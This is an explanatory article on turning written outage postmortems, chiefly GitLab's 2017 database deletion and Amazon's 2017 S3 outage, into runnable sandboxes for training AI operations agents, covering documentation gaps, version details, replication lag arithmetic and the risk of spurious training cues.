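# Rebuilding runnable sandboxes from written outage reports

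## What an outage report records and what a runnable sandbox needs

An outage report is a written account of what happened when a service failed, why it happened and how people responded. Engineers usually call it a postmortem. Companies that run online services write these reports to avoid repeating a failure, and many publish a version for their customers. A rebuilt sandbox is an isolated running system built to reproduce a reported outage, so that a person or a program can encounter the same hazard without putting a live service at risk. The program is usually an AI agent, a language model that operates a computer by issuing commands and choosing each next step based on the output.

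To turn an outage report into a runnable sandbox, a person or a language model has to extract the facts from the prose, fill in whatever is missing, build the system, check that it breaks for the right reason, and record an agent working in it. No published study appears to measure this whole process, from prose to trained agent, so the evidence covers only individual steps. Throughout, it matters whether the sandbox fails for the reason the report gives and how much invented detail the training examples can contain before an agent learns the wrong cues. Both depend on what the report contained.

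### Who writes the reports, and for whom

Engineers first stop the damage, then rest, and only then investigate. Many companies want the analysis finished within 36 to 48 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*. People who took part in the response usually write the report, but some companies now employ incident analysts. In InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, Courtney Nash, a lead researcher of the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of outage reports, compared their skills to a journalist's. An analyst interviews the responders, gathers chat logs and monitoring data, and assembles a single narrative. The raw material therefore contains much more detail than the finished report, and most of it stays inside the company.

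*Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, summarises the standard recommendations, which are to record the causes of a failure, the wider context, the reasons behind decisions, the attempts at mitigation and the lessons. Many organisations have no process for doing so. Where the records exist, engineers use them to recognise problems. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) explains that an engineer who has seen a class of fault before can go from the symptoms straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to reason from first principles.

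Public reports have other readers, mainly customers who want to know whether they can safely rely on the service. When VOID launched, USENIX, the computing systems association, cautioned that such reports may be biased or incomplete. They also vary widely in form. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) counted 1,856 reports up to March 2022, ranging from social media posts and news articles to full retrospectives. Later that year VOID held almost 10,000. For about 7,000 incidents, *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) drew on status pages, where companies post brief notices about a service's health.

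### What a report contains and what it omits

A full report normally has a timeline, a cause, a statement of impact and a list of remedies. The timeline in *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023), from the monitoring software company Datadog, is a good example. An upgrade of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on a Linux machine, set off the outage at 06:00 UTC. Monitoring detected a problem at 06:03, two engineering teams received a page at 06:08, and by 06:32 the responders knew the outage was global. At 07:20 they traced it to a failure in Kubernetes, the software that runs applications across a cluster of machines.

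The timeline has one entry between 06:32 and 07:20, for additional responders joining. It doesn't record which dashboards they opened in those 48 minutes, which commands they typed, what output they saw or which explanations they dropped. An agent in the same position would have to produce that material itself.

Accounts of near misses, where engineers had to intervene but customers noticed nothing, preserve more of the engineers' false leads and doubts. Nash's 2022 slides annotate one from GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, about an expired certificate. The engineers could not explain why the site was still online. While they were troubleshooting, a production server stopped responding, and every solution they considered required the same risky restart of all services at once. Such accounts are unusually valuable for training because they show people noticing a hazard and working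 around it in time. They are also rare, making up less than 1% of VOID's first 1,803 reports, according to ITOps Times. Near misses are harder to detect, they seldom trigger a formal review, and publishing them can hurt a company's reputation.

Surveys have measured the other gaps. In the most cited, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues read 1,247 news items and public postmortems on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They found the length of the outage for 69% of cases, the root cause for 40% and the fix for only 24%. For 345 of the outages, more than half, they could establish neither cause nor fix. Even a stated cause could be too vague to act on. "Due to a configuration problem" might mean that an operator entered a wrong setting or that a software bug corrupted a correct one, which would require different sandboxes. The sample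 mixes news items with engineers' own accounts, so these percentages understate what a proper postmortem offers, but they are a fair guide to what someone collecting public material in bulk will find.

The share is lower still in VOID's 2021 edition, where only about a quarter of the reports identified a root cause, according to InfoQ. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, because Nash and others argue that complex systems rarely fail for a single reason and that writers should list contributing factors instead. This is reasonable for learning from incidents, but it makes rebuilding harder because the sandbox must reproduce every condition that had to coincide.

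Length is a rough measure of how much a report records, and many reports are short. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (Aldea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, examined 1,268 VOID reports dated 2022 to 2024 and found a mean length of 1,094 characters. Most followed a formula in which a service has a problem, the company resolves it and monitoring continues, which gives an engineer little useful information. After dropping reports under 750 characters, Aldea had 348 left, with a mean length of 3,117 characters, or about a page.

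### How well language models extract the facts

A language model will often do the first step, reading the report, and its accuracy can be measured. For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), Chu, Ilager and colleagues collected 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services. Annotators labelled 460 of them by hand. Six models then filled in fields such as the service affected, the start and end times and the category of failure. A field counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

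The best average was about 95% on Amazon's reports, 81% on Microsoft's and 77% on Google's, but individual scores varied widely. On Google's reports, the models got the start time right in 26% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. On Microsoft's, they chose the right category of root cause in 53% to 74%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score for location on Amazon's reports from 48% to 97%, so some of the error comes from not knowing the labelling conventions more than from misunderstanding the reports. Aldea got a similar overall figure, above 80%, with GPT-4.1 Mini, though on only 34 reports that one student had labelled.

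The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model does not help with facts that the report's writer left out. Chu and colleagues could test how well models extract root causes only on Microsoft's reports, because Amazon and Google did not disclose causes in detail.

One response is to filter out weak postmortems, which is the first step in *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summarising incident logs. To pass, a report must explain why the failure happened, describe specific technical behaviour during it, name the components and their roles, give a timeline from detection to recovery, and mention signals that would have shown up in logs. Anything vague or merely implied counts as missing. The filter is meant to ensure that the system's structure can be inferred well enough to write a script that generates plausible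 logs. A runnable sandbox needs more information than this because it must also respond to whatever the agent does.

### The layers of a sandbox

The environments in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) suggest the minimum a runnable sandbox needs. Each task deploys a real application to a temporary cluster, injects a fault and keeps up a steady load of requests. A sandbox for an outage in which somebody typed the wrong command also needs the conditions that made the command look sensible, namely the account's permissions and the traces left by earlier users. The last part is the verifier, a program that checks the state of the system to determine whether the agent did the task properly.

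| Layer | What the builder must supply | What a report normally gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and network | Machines, their names, the connections between them | Main components and their roles, in the better reports |
| Software versions | An exact release of each program | Product names, seldom release numbers |
| Data | Files and database contents of a realistic size | The amount lost or affected |
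| Load | Requests arriving at a set rate and in a set mix | A direction ("increased load"), sometimes a source |
| Fault | The conditions that start the failure | The best-covered layer in a full postmortem, missing from most short notices |
| Permissions | What each account may read, change or delete | Little, unless permissions contributed to the outage |
| History | Shell history, old notes, half-finished work | Almost nothing |
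| Verifier | A test of the final state | The remedy, which suggests a test |

Even a well-documented case provides little detail for most items in the right-hand column. The structured summary *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* covers GitLab's accidental database deletion in 2017. It names the database product, the primary and standby servers, the backup arrangements and the 300 GB of data removed, but contains no version number, host name or command.

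### Documented, implied and invented detail

A sandbox needs details that the report lacks, and how far anyone should trust a detail depends on where it came from. Documented details are written in the report, like the systemd upgrade at 06:00 in Datadog's timeline. Implied details follow from the report or from how the software works. For example, systemd runs only on Linux, so the affected machines ran Linux even if that isn't in the report. Invented details have no source. If the builder calls the first machine `web-prod-03` because it needs a name, that name is invented.

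Gap filling is the use of a language model to supply the implied and invented details that a sandbox needs to run. The distinction between these two kinds of detail is less firm than the definitions suggest, because a model may infer a default setting correctly for one release of a program and wrongly for the next, with equally plausible results. Most inventions are harmless, but even a machine's name matters if an agent uses it to decide which server is safe to erase.

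### Why anyone would train on rebuilt outages

The product of a sandbox is a set of trajectories. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and commands in one attempt at a task. Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which an existing model learns to imitate such examples. The training program presents the trajectory up to step *t* and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the recorded next step more probable, which means minimising

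L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is what the agent saw at step *t* and aₜ is what it then thought and typed. The formula rewards any feature of the observations that predicts the next action, so an invented detail can become a spurious cue, one that goes with the right action in the training data without being a reason for it. The verifier helps by letting the trainer keep only the attempts that succeeded. It also makes reinforcement learning possible, in which the model practises and learns from its scores.

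Current agents particularly need this kind of experience. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* compares them to an on-call engineer hired for a single incident, because they start each incident with no knowledge from earlier ones and discard what they learned afterwards. Live systems are a poor place to practise, since every failed attempt harms real customers.

A single company has few past incidents to train on directly, though doing so seems easier than building sandboxes. For each incident, the company has the metrics and logs from the time, a record of what the responders did and, once the postmortem is finished, an agreed cause against which to score an answer. But a well-run service might produce two dozen substantial postmortems a year, and a better one would produce fewer, whereas coding models learned from millions of problems that a machine could check. Pooling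 reports across companies helps less than the totals suggest. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, for example, searched the more than 10,000 reports in VOID for terms related to automation, found 459 and kept 189 for analysis.

A recorded incident also shows only the results of the actions the engineers took. If an engineer restarted a server, the record shows what happened next, but not what an agent would have found by checking the disk first. A running sandbox can respond to either action. The builder can rerun it many times with different loads, machine names and amounts of data, and knows the true cause each time because they put it there.

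Under this scheme, the few real incidents can be used as seeds, each the starting point for a family of sandboxes, or as a validation set, held back to test whether the sandboxes behave like the real thing. The same incident should not be used for both, since a sandbox built from a report will naturally match it. With two dozen reports a year, perhaps a quarter of them detailed enough to rebuild, the validation set will be small. Varying a sandbox's load or machine names does not add real incidents to that set, nor does it add a dependency that nobody had written down.

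## Rebuilding GitLab's 2017 database deletion from a detailed report

On the night of 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer trying to repair a standby database deleted the primary instead. The outage is unusually well documented. GitLab's full *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, published on 10 February, includes the host names and version numbers that the structured summary lacks. GitLab (2017) published a shorter account on 1 February. *Database Incident* (zph, 2017) is a saved copy of the working notes that GitLab kept in a public document during the recovery.

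### What happened

GitLab.com stored its projects, comments and user accounts in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. One server, db1, accepted all writes. A standby server, db2, kept a copy and would take over if db1 failed. PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log (WAL) before altering the tables, and the standby stays current by receiving this log over the network and replaying it.

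At about 17:20 UTC the engineer copied the production database to staging, the environment where GitLab tested changes. GitLab normally did this once a day, but he was about to test a way of spreading load over several servers and wanted fresher data. During the evening spammers flooded the site with snippets, and the database slowed until many users could not post comments. GitLab later found that a background job had added to the load by deleting everything attached to an employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had scheduled the account for removal by mistake.

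The standby, db2, was missing about 4 GB of changes by the time engineers looked at it, and db1 had already removed log files that db2 still needed. GitLab kept no archive of old log files, so engineers had to empty db2's data directory and copy the whole database again.

An engineer emptied the data directory on db2, the secondary database server, and started pg_basebackup, PostgreSQL's tool for copying a database, to copy the data again from the primary, db1. The tool hung without useful output, even in verbose mode. After a few attempts, it reported that db1 had no replication connections to spare. The engineers raised the limit, `max_wal_senders`, from 3 to 32. That required a restart, but db1 would not start again because its settings required too many semaphores, operating-system counters used to coordinate processes. The engineers fixed this by cutting the maximum number of client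 connections from 8,000 to 2,000, but pg_basebackup still hung. Someone ran strace, which lists a program's requests to the operating system, and learned only that pg_basebackup was waiting for something.

Around 23:30, the engineer began to suspect that the earlier attempts had left files in db2's data directory. He meant to delete that directory again but ran the command on db1. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

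Since db2 was already empty, GitLab turned to its backups. The storage bucket for daily backups had nothing in it, and disk snapshots did not cover the database servers. The best surviving copy was from 17:20, and moving it back from slow staging disks took about 18 hours. GitLab lost roughly six hours of changes, affecting an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Peterse, the engineer, later wrote in *What it was like working for GitLab* that he wasn't sure what would have happened without that copy.

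### Where the documents disagree

GitLab's own documents conflict. The replication alert came at 22:00 in the first account and around 23:00 in the postmortem. GitLab's *Set PostgreSQL's max_connections to a sane value*, an issue written the day after the outage, says the engineers raised `max_wal_senders` to 16 instead of 32. The first account counts five backup and replication techniques, and the postmortem lists four. Database consultant Brent Ozar's *SQL Server DBA's Guide to the Gitlab Outage* counts seven layers of protection in the live notes.

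Most of these differences are harmless, but the order of events affects what an agent will find. In the first account, the shortage of replication connections comes before the silent hang, but in the postmortem the tool hangs first and the shortage appears only after several attempts. The second order makes more sense, because every attempt opens a connection and a few abandoned ones could use up a limit of three. Simon Riggs, a PostgreSQL developer, gave another explanation in his reply to GitLab, now online as EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017). He thought somebody had shut the standby down abruptly, leaving its old connection open on db1. The builder has to pick one explanation, because an agent that lists the connections on db1 will see the result.

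A workable rule is to take causes from the postmortem, because GitLab had ten days to investigate before publishing it, and commands and screen output from the live notes. Some details appear only in the follow-up tasks that GitLab's engineers opened. For example, the appearance of the shell prompt comes from *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts*.

| Element | What the sandbox uses | Status | Basis |
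|---|---|---|---|
| Host names | `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com` | Documented | Postmortem |
| Database release | PostgreSQL 9.6.0 | Documented | Live notes |
| Database size | About 300 GB | Documented | Postmortem |
| Database contents | Made-up users, projects and comments in GitLab's table layout | Layout implied, rows invented | GitLab publishes its source code |
| Cause of the load | Spam snippets and the removal of one account | Documented | Postmortem |
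| Write rate | 12 MB/s | Invented | No published figure |
| Lag at the alert | About 4 GB | Documented | First account |
| Loss of log files | No archive, no reserved log for db2, few old files kept | Missing archive documented, the rest implied | Otherwise db2 could have caught up |
| Replication connections | Limit of 3, later 32 | Documented | Postmortem, though one issue has 16 |
| Semaphore limit | Between 126 and 500 sets | Implied | 8,000 connections failed and 2,000 worked |
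| Copying tool | Several minutes without output | Silence documented, cause implied | Behaviour of early 9.6 releases |
| Backup job | A 9.2 program run against a 9.6 database, with no alert arriving | Documented | Postmortem |
| Shell prompt | User name and `db1` in green, path in blue | Documented | GitLab's task to change it |
| Delete command | `rm -Rvf` on the data directory | Path and options documented, full line implied | First account and live notes |
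| Earlier shell history | Months of routine maintenance | Invented | Nothing published |

### Why the exact release matters

The postmortem gives the version as PostgreSQL 9.6, which isn't precise enough to install because of the silent copying tool. The day after the postmortem came out, Banck (2017) explained the silence to PostgreSQL's developers in *gitlab post-mortem*. Before a copy can begin, the primary has to complete a checkpoint, writing the changed data it holds in memory to disk. By default it does this slowly to avoid overloading the disks. Riggs put the typical wait at about four minutes. One of GitLab's follow-up tasks, *Improve PostgreSQL replication documentation/runbooks*, was to warn engineers that the wait could last ten minutes.

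Banck proposed that the tool should announce what it was waiting for, and Hagander (2017) applied the change two weeks later. Banck's *Back-patch checkpoint clarification docs and pg_basebackup updates* records that the developers then added it to the 9.6 series. The newest 9.6 release therefore includes a tool that explains the delay in verbose mode. An agent using it would have little reason to think the copy was stuck, and so would have no motive for the second deletion. The live notes give the exact release, 9.6.0, in a reminder to upgrade it.

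Even with the right release, the wait will occur only under load. A small, idle database has almost nothing to write to disk, so its checkpoint finishes almost immediately. The builder therefore has to keep write traffic running while the agent attempts the repair.

The failed restart is also tied to the release. For 9.6, the manual in Postgres Pro's *Managing Kernel Resources* gives the number of semaphore sets the server needs:

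sets = ⌈(max_connections + autovacuum_max_workers + max_worker_processes + 5) / 16⌉

With the usual defaults of 3 autovacuum workers and 8 background workers, PostgreSQL needs 126 semaphore sets for 2,000 connections and 501 for 8,000. If no other program uses semaphore sets, any system limit from 126 to 500 reproduces both the failure and the fix. GitLab never published its limit, which may have come from its installation package. *Set sysctl kernel.sem for postgresql max connections* (Nijhof, 2015) had configured that package for "2000+" connections. But the 8,000 setting dated from May 2016 and had caused no trouble until the failure. In its issue about the setting, GitLab suspected that some other kernel parameter had changed since. A limit lowered while the database was running would go unnoticed until the next restart.

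Later releases of PostgreSQL use a different kind of semaphore on Linux that has no specific kernel limit, according to PostgreSQL's *Managing Kernel Resources*. A sandbox built on one of these releases cannot reproduce this restart failure, even if the builder copies the two settings exactly.

A language model filling gaps can also damage a detail that the postmortem got nearly right. GitLab called 3 the default for `max_wal_senders`, but the default in PostgreSQL's 9.3 manual is zero, which turns replication off. The 3 presumably came from GitLab's own package. A model that changed the 3 to PostgreSQL's default would leave the standby unable to connect.

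### How replication lag builds up

Suppose the primary writes log at a rate *w* and the standby replays it at a rate *r*. While the standby is behind, the lag *L* changes at the difference between the two:

dL/dt = w − r

If the primary writes 12 MB/s and the standby replays 5 MB/s, the lag grows by 7 MB every second. It reaches 4 GB, or 4,000 MB, after 4,000 / 7 ≈ 571 seconds, or about nine and a half minutes. The standby then shows the database as it was 4,000 / 12 ≈ 333 seconds earlier, or about five and a half minutes. If blocking the spammers cuts writes to 2 MB/s, the lag shrinks by 3 MB/s and clears in about 22 minutes. Only the 4 GB figure comes from GitLab; the rates are invented, and many other pairs would produce the same lag.

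GitLab's *Database Replication Lag from 10.2.0-RC2-ee Deploy* provides real catch-up rates for standbys from a later incident. In November 2017 a deployment started a job that tried to update all 4.7 million rows of one table. Replication lag peaked at 27 GB at 21:08, and engineers had stopped the job by 21:10. The lag was 25 GB at 21:14, 15 GB at 21:33, 6.8 GB at 21:44 and 50 MB at 21:59, which implies that the standbys gained on the primary at between 7.5 and 12.4 MB/s. At 21:17 an engineer roughly estimated that catching up would take 45 minutes, and it took 42.

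A standby first receives the log and stores it on its own disk, then replays it. If only the replay is slow, the standby already has the log it needs and can catch up even after the primary deletes its files. At GitLab, the primary deleted log files that db2 still needed, so db2 must have been slow to receive them. A builder who slows only the replay gets a convincing 4 GB of lag, but the standby recovers on its own. Limiting the network connection to 5 MB/s works better. Replay can't run faster than the log arrives, so the arithmetic above still holds.

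The primary must also discard the log before the standby has received it. PostgreSQL's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers*, from the 9.6 manual, describes three ways to prevent this: archiving the log, keeping a fixed number of old files, or setting up a replication slot, which makes the primary keep the log until the standby has received it. GitLab had no archive. Since db1 still discarded the log too early, GitLab must also have had no working slot for db2, and db1 must have kept fewer old files than db2 needed. Each file is 16 MB, so a lag of 4 GB is about 250 files.

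When a standby requests a file that has been removed, it logs the failure. GitLab's db2 had the same problem again on 11 February, and *Backup system and replication is not working* records the message, "requested WAL segment 0000000200000A74000000A1 has already been removed". A sandbox with the right settings produces the same line with a different file number, so nobody has to write it by hand.

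### A real lag and a printed number

The sandbox needs a real second server so that the replication lag responds to what the agent does. Blocking the spam makes the lag fall, and stopping the standby makes it grow at the full write rate. A script that printed "4.1 GB behind" whenever the agent asked would be much simpler, but its output wouldn't reflect these changes. The agent can measure the lag by comparing `pg_current_xlog_location()` on db1 with `pg_last_xlog_receive_location()` on db2. The list of running processes, PostgreSQL's table of connected standbys and the log files on disk show the same state, and they all change together.

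A script could calculate the lag from the equation instead of printing a constant, but its author would have to foresee every action that might affect either rate. An agent can also check a second source and discover that the lag is simulated. A fixed number may be good enough for an exercise in reading a dashboard. But when the task is to repair replication, the trajectory will show correct repairs having no effect, and a model trained on enough of these trajectories could learn to abandon correct repairs.

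### Is 4 GB a warning sign?

In his reply to GitLab on 1 February, Riggs wrote that a lag of 4 GB is at times normal and should not have caused major concern, and that restarting replication had probably been unnecessary. He did not know that db1 had removed log files db2 still needed, which GitLab disclosed only in the postmortem. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a standby in that position needs a fresh copy of the database if there is no archive. His point about the lag holds up well, because in November the lag was almost seven times larger and the standbys caught up once engineers stopped the job.

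An operator can therefore use the message about a removed file, but not the size of the lag, to decide whether to rebuild the standby. If every training sandbox with 4 GB of lag ended in a rebuild, the size of the lag would become a spurious cue. A builder can prevent this with a second version in which db2 is just as far behind but db1 still has the files, so the right course is to reduce the load and wait.

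An alarm threshold can't replace this judgement. GitLab's November alert went off when the lag passed two minutes. At the rates in the worked example, the alert would go off after about three and a half minutes, at 1.4 GB, when the standby might still recover without help.

### The backups that were not there

Reproducing the failed backups requires a third machine, because GitLab ran the backup job on an application server. GitLab's installation package included two releases of PostgreSQL and chose between them by reading a version file in the database's data directory. An application server has no such directory, so the package fell back to release 9.2. The 9.2 backup program, pg_dump, stopped with an error when run against a 9.6 database. The scheduler sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the authentication it required.

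This is the most completely documented part of the outage. A builder can reproduce it almost exactly by installing both releases, scheduling the job and configuring a mail server to reject the alerts. The programs then produce the real error text. The builder still has to invent the time of day the job runs. They also have to invent exactly what the job leaves behind, because the first account mentions both backup files of a few bytes and an empty bucket, and GitLab never reconciled the two.

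Copying all this is useful even though the task is about deleting the wrong directory, because a careful agent will look for a backup before it deletes anything. If the sandbox has no backup system, that check finds nothing meaningful, and the trajectory cannot show why it was worth making.

### Shell prompts and shell history

The prompt is the text a terminal displays before each command. According to GitLab's task to change it, the prompt on the primary looked like `yorickpeterse@db1:~$`, with the user and host in green and the path in blue. Production and staging used the same colours, and the prompt showed only the first part of the host name. Staging also had a db1, so an engineer could not tell the two apart from the prompt. The builder should keep the format but invent a user name, because GitLab decided after the outage to stop publishing the names of engineers involved in incidents.

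GitLab's plan to make prompts bold red for production and yellow for staging would not have distinguished db1 from db2 that night, because both were production servers. The prompts would still have differed only by the digit in the server's name, which the old prompt already showed.

The delete command has to be pieced together from two sources. The first account gives the path, `/var/opt/gitlab/postgresql/data`. The options come from the live notes, where a colleague quoted `rm -Rvf` when saying the files couldn't be recovered. With `v`, the command would have printed the name of every file it removed. PostgreSQL's data directory belongs to a special user, and the `$` in the prompt marks an ordinary one, so the engineer must have used `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, or switched to another user first. GitLab didn't record which.

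Linux shells normally save the commands a user types in a history file, separately for each user and each machine. An agent may well read these files to see what its predecessors tried. GitLab published none of them, but the accounts imply which commands were run on which machine. The connection limit changes and the restarts belong in the history on db1, while the first deletion, the pg_basebackup attempts and the use of strace belong in the history on db2. This also suggests how the accident became possible, because the repair required work on both machines and the engineer probably had a terminal open on each. A sandbox that gives the agent access only to db2 removes the risk of running a command on the wrong machine.

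The postmortem confirms only the copying command's name and its `--verbose` option. GitLab's current operating instructions, *Adding a PostgreSQL replica*, include a complete command. Copying it into a history from 2017 would be a mistake because it includes `-c fast`, which requests an immediate checkpoint and so shortens the wait that confused the engineers. In the current instructions, the operator also renames the old data directory instead of deleting it, and the replication account is called `gitlab-replicator` rather than `gitlab_replicator`, as in GitLab's 2017 task.

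The database software can also introduce anachronisms of this kind. PostgreSQL 10, released in October 2017, replaced "xlog" with "wal" and "location" with "lsn" throughout, so `pg_current_xlog_location()` became `pg_current_wal_lsn()` (PostgreSQL, *Release 10*, 2017). A language model that has read a lot of recent documentation is likely to write the newer name, which fails on a 9.6 server. The history would then show an engineer routinely using a command that could never have worked. The same release added columns for replication delay to the table of connected standbys and removed the `-x` option of pg_basebackup, so a model could also include features that 9.6 lacked or omit ones it had.

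The developers renamed the `pg_xlog` directory because users had occasionally assumed that it contained only inessential log files and deleted it, permanently losing data. An agent on 9.6 might make the same mistake while trying to free disk space, but a sandbox on a modern release no longer has the misleading name.

Running every invented command on the finished servers, with PostgreSQL fixed at 9.6.0, catches most wrong names but not a shell history that is implausible as a whole. PostgreSQL numbers positions in its log by counting bytes, and on 11 February GitLab's log had reached A74/A1000000, or about 11.5 TB. A new server's log starts close to zero, which doesn't match a shell history covering a year of heavy use.

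The builder can base older history entries on real events. GitLab's *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* describes engineers logging in to the same db1 two months before the deletion, running queries and then issuing `VACUUM FULL project_authorizations`, which compacts a table. They typed that command into the database's own client, so it belongs in the client's history file, not the shell's. The builder still has to invent the routine commands between such events.

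### What retellings add

A model asked to rebuild a famous outage may draw on retellings as well as on the original documents. kmcd.dev's *The Incident Log* tells the GitLab story as a joke, in a fictional chat between a tired administrator and a helpful developer. It still resembles a primary source, because each message has a timestamp to the minute and the administrator's prompt reads `root@db1`. But in the chat, only 4.5 KB of data remains, a million times less than the documented 4.5 GB, and the backups have been failing "since version 8.1", a detail that appears nowhere in GitLab's accounts.

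The chat also simplifies the cause. Its administrator deletes the data directory once, so that db2 can fetch a fresh copy. The chat omits the hanging tool, the restart and the suspicion about leftover files. A sandbox based on this version would still end with an empty primary, but an agent would never face the confusion that led to the second deletion.

Retellings written for teaching also change details. One version of Engineering Playbook's *GitLab 2017* says that replication had been broken for days, whereas GitLab's documents say it failed that evening. Another version gives the command as `sudo rm -rf`. The `sudo` is a reasonable inference from the file permissions, but `-rf` omits the `v` flag, which prints the file names on the screen. Both versions present these details as facts, so the text alone gives a model no way to distinguish the inferred details from the wrong ones. A builder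 should treat any detail that appears only in a retelling as invented.

### The last safe point

The first deletion was on db2, which could not catch up and needed a fresh copy. Replacing the data made sense, but deleting the old copy first was a poor method. An outside administrator, in *my take on the gitlab issue* (2017), objected that a repair meant to restore redundancy had begun by reducing it, and recommended moving the old directory aside. If the engineers had done that, db2 would have kept everything up to the moment replication stopped, and GitLab might have lost about an hour of data instead of six. Moving the directory aside requires room for two copies of the database, so the sandbox's disks must be large enough to allow it.

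A cautious operator would have stopped before the second deletion, because nothing forced a decision. The site was running and, according to the live notes, the load had returned to normal. The engineer had meant to finish work at about 23:00 local time, and it was now past midnight in the Netherlands. A colleague who knew that pg_basebackup waits silently was not around. Leaving the tool alone for another ten minutes would probably have shown whether it was working. Otherwise, GitLab could have run without a standby until someone rested took over, though any fault on db1 in the meantime would have been serious.

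The available evidence was also against the theory of leftover files. pg_basebackup normally prints an error when it finds files in its target directory, and it had printed none. Listing the directory before deleting it would have shown a full database where the engineer expected next to nothing. Querying PostgreSQL would have shown that the server was not a standby. Riggs suggested building that check into the repair script so that nobody had to remember it. Even without running another command, the engineer could have seen `db1` in the shell prompt.

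## Outages that depend on scale or on unwritten dependencies

GitLab's outage can be rebuilt on three machines, and anyone can install the software that failed. The outage that hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) four weeks later cannot be rebuilt this way, because its storage service, S3, runs on private software and AWS did not disclose how many servers were involved.

### A mistyped command at Amazon

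On 28 February 2017, the S3 team was investigating why billing was running slowly in its Northern Virginia region. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, a team member following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one input was wrong, and the command removed a larger set of servers that supported two other subsystems, index and placement. The index subsystem keeps the location of every object, and S3 needs it for every read, listing, write and deletion. The placement subsystem allocates space for new objects and depends on the index. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests during the restart.

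The index subsystem began serving reads at 12:26 and had fully recovered by 1:18. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54, four hours and 17 minutes after the command. AWS had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. The restart, including its checks on the stored metadata, took longer than AWS expected. AWS later changed the removal tool to work more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

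A builder can reproduce the command and the missing limit with a dozen small processes that act as index, placement and billing servers, plus a removal tool that stops whichever ones the operator selects. But the builder has to invent the faulty input that starts the failure, because AWS did not say what it was. A wrong number alone would explain the result only if the subsystems shared servers. Otherwise the input probably selected servers by name or group. A language model is unlikely to mistype, so the sandbox needs another way to cause the same mistake, such as an old playbook whose server pattern now matches too many machines.

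The restart time is harder to reproduce. A dozen processes restart in seconds, so the builder has to slow them down. A check that reads a million records at 100 per second takes 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes, which is close to the time S3 needed before it could answer reads. The record count and the read rate are both invented. An agent that inspects the process will find it idle between records and may reasonably try to speed it up, which AWS's engineers probably couldn't do.

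The largest gap in AWS's account is why this loss of capacity forced a full restart, since AWS designs these subsystems to lose significant capacity with little effect on customers. The remaining servers may have been unable to handle the traffic, in which case an agent could block requests and add servers. Or too few copies of some essential data may have survived, in which case adding servers would not help. Both explanations fit the account, but they require different repairs, so the builder has to choose one.

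### Dependencies that nobody had written down

One objection to training agents in rebuilt systems is that a model contains only the failures its builder knew about. Someone modelling S3 from its playbooks in January 2017 would have simulated the command to remove a few billing servers and seen little effect. The model would have lacked the path from that command to the index. An agent trained on it could have handled every failure it contained and still been unprepared for the actual outage.

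This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prepare agents for new outages. It matters less for rebuilding old ones, because the published account supplies part of what was missing. A builder today knows that the command could reach the index and that placement needed the index. The account also reveals a dependency outside storage. AWS could not update its public status page until 11:37 because the page's administration console relied on S3. It is still unknown why the subsystems had to restart. It is also unclear how well S3 fits the objection, since AWS did not say whether its engineers already knew which subsystems those servers supported. AWS reported surprise only at how long the restart took.

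*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that began when air conditioning failed and a server's processor overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep. A load balancer, which distributes work among servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The two programs affected each other through temperature. Designers rarely model temperature, but it is easy to add to a sandbox once someone has described the incident.

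The objection is also weaker when the sandbox runs the real software, because that software includes its own dependencies. GitLab's failed restart would occur in a sandbox with the right release and settings even if the builder knew nothing about semaphores. S3's software is private, so a builder can't reproduce its dependencies this way.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Some failures continue after engineers have repaired whatever started them. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and observed that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

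In the AWS outage of October 2025, EC2, AWS's computer rental service, took more than 11 hours to recover after engineers had fixed the original fault. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) reconstructs the outage from AWS's postmortem. At 11:48 PM on 19 October, two automated programs updating the same address record interfered with each other and left it empty, which cut off DynamoDB, an AWS database. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 AM, but by then the program that manages EC2's machines had lost its leases on many of them. It tried to set up new leases across the whole region and could not keep up. Engineers got it working at 5:28 AM, but the surge in new leases then overloaded the program that manages EC2's network. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 PM.

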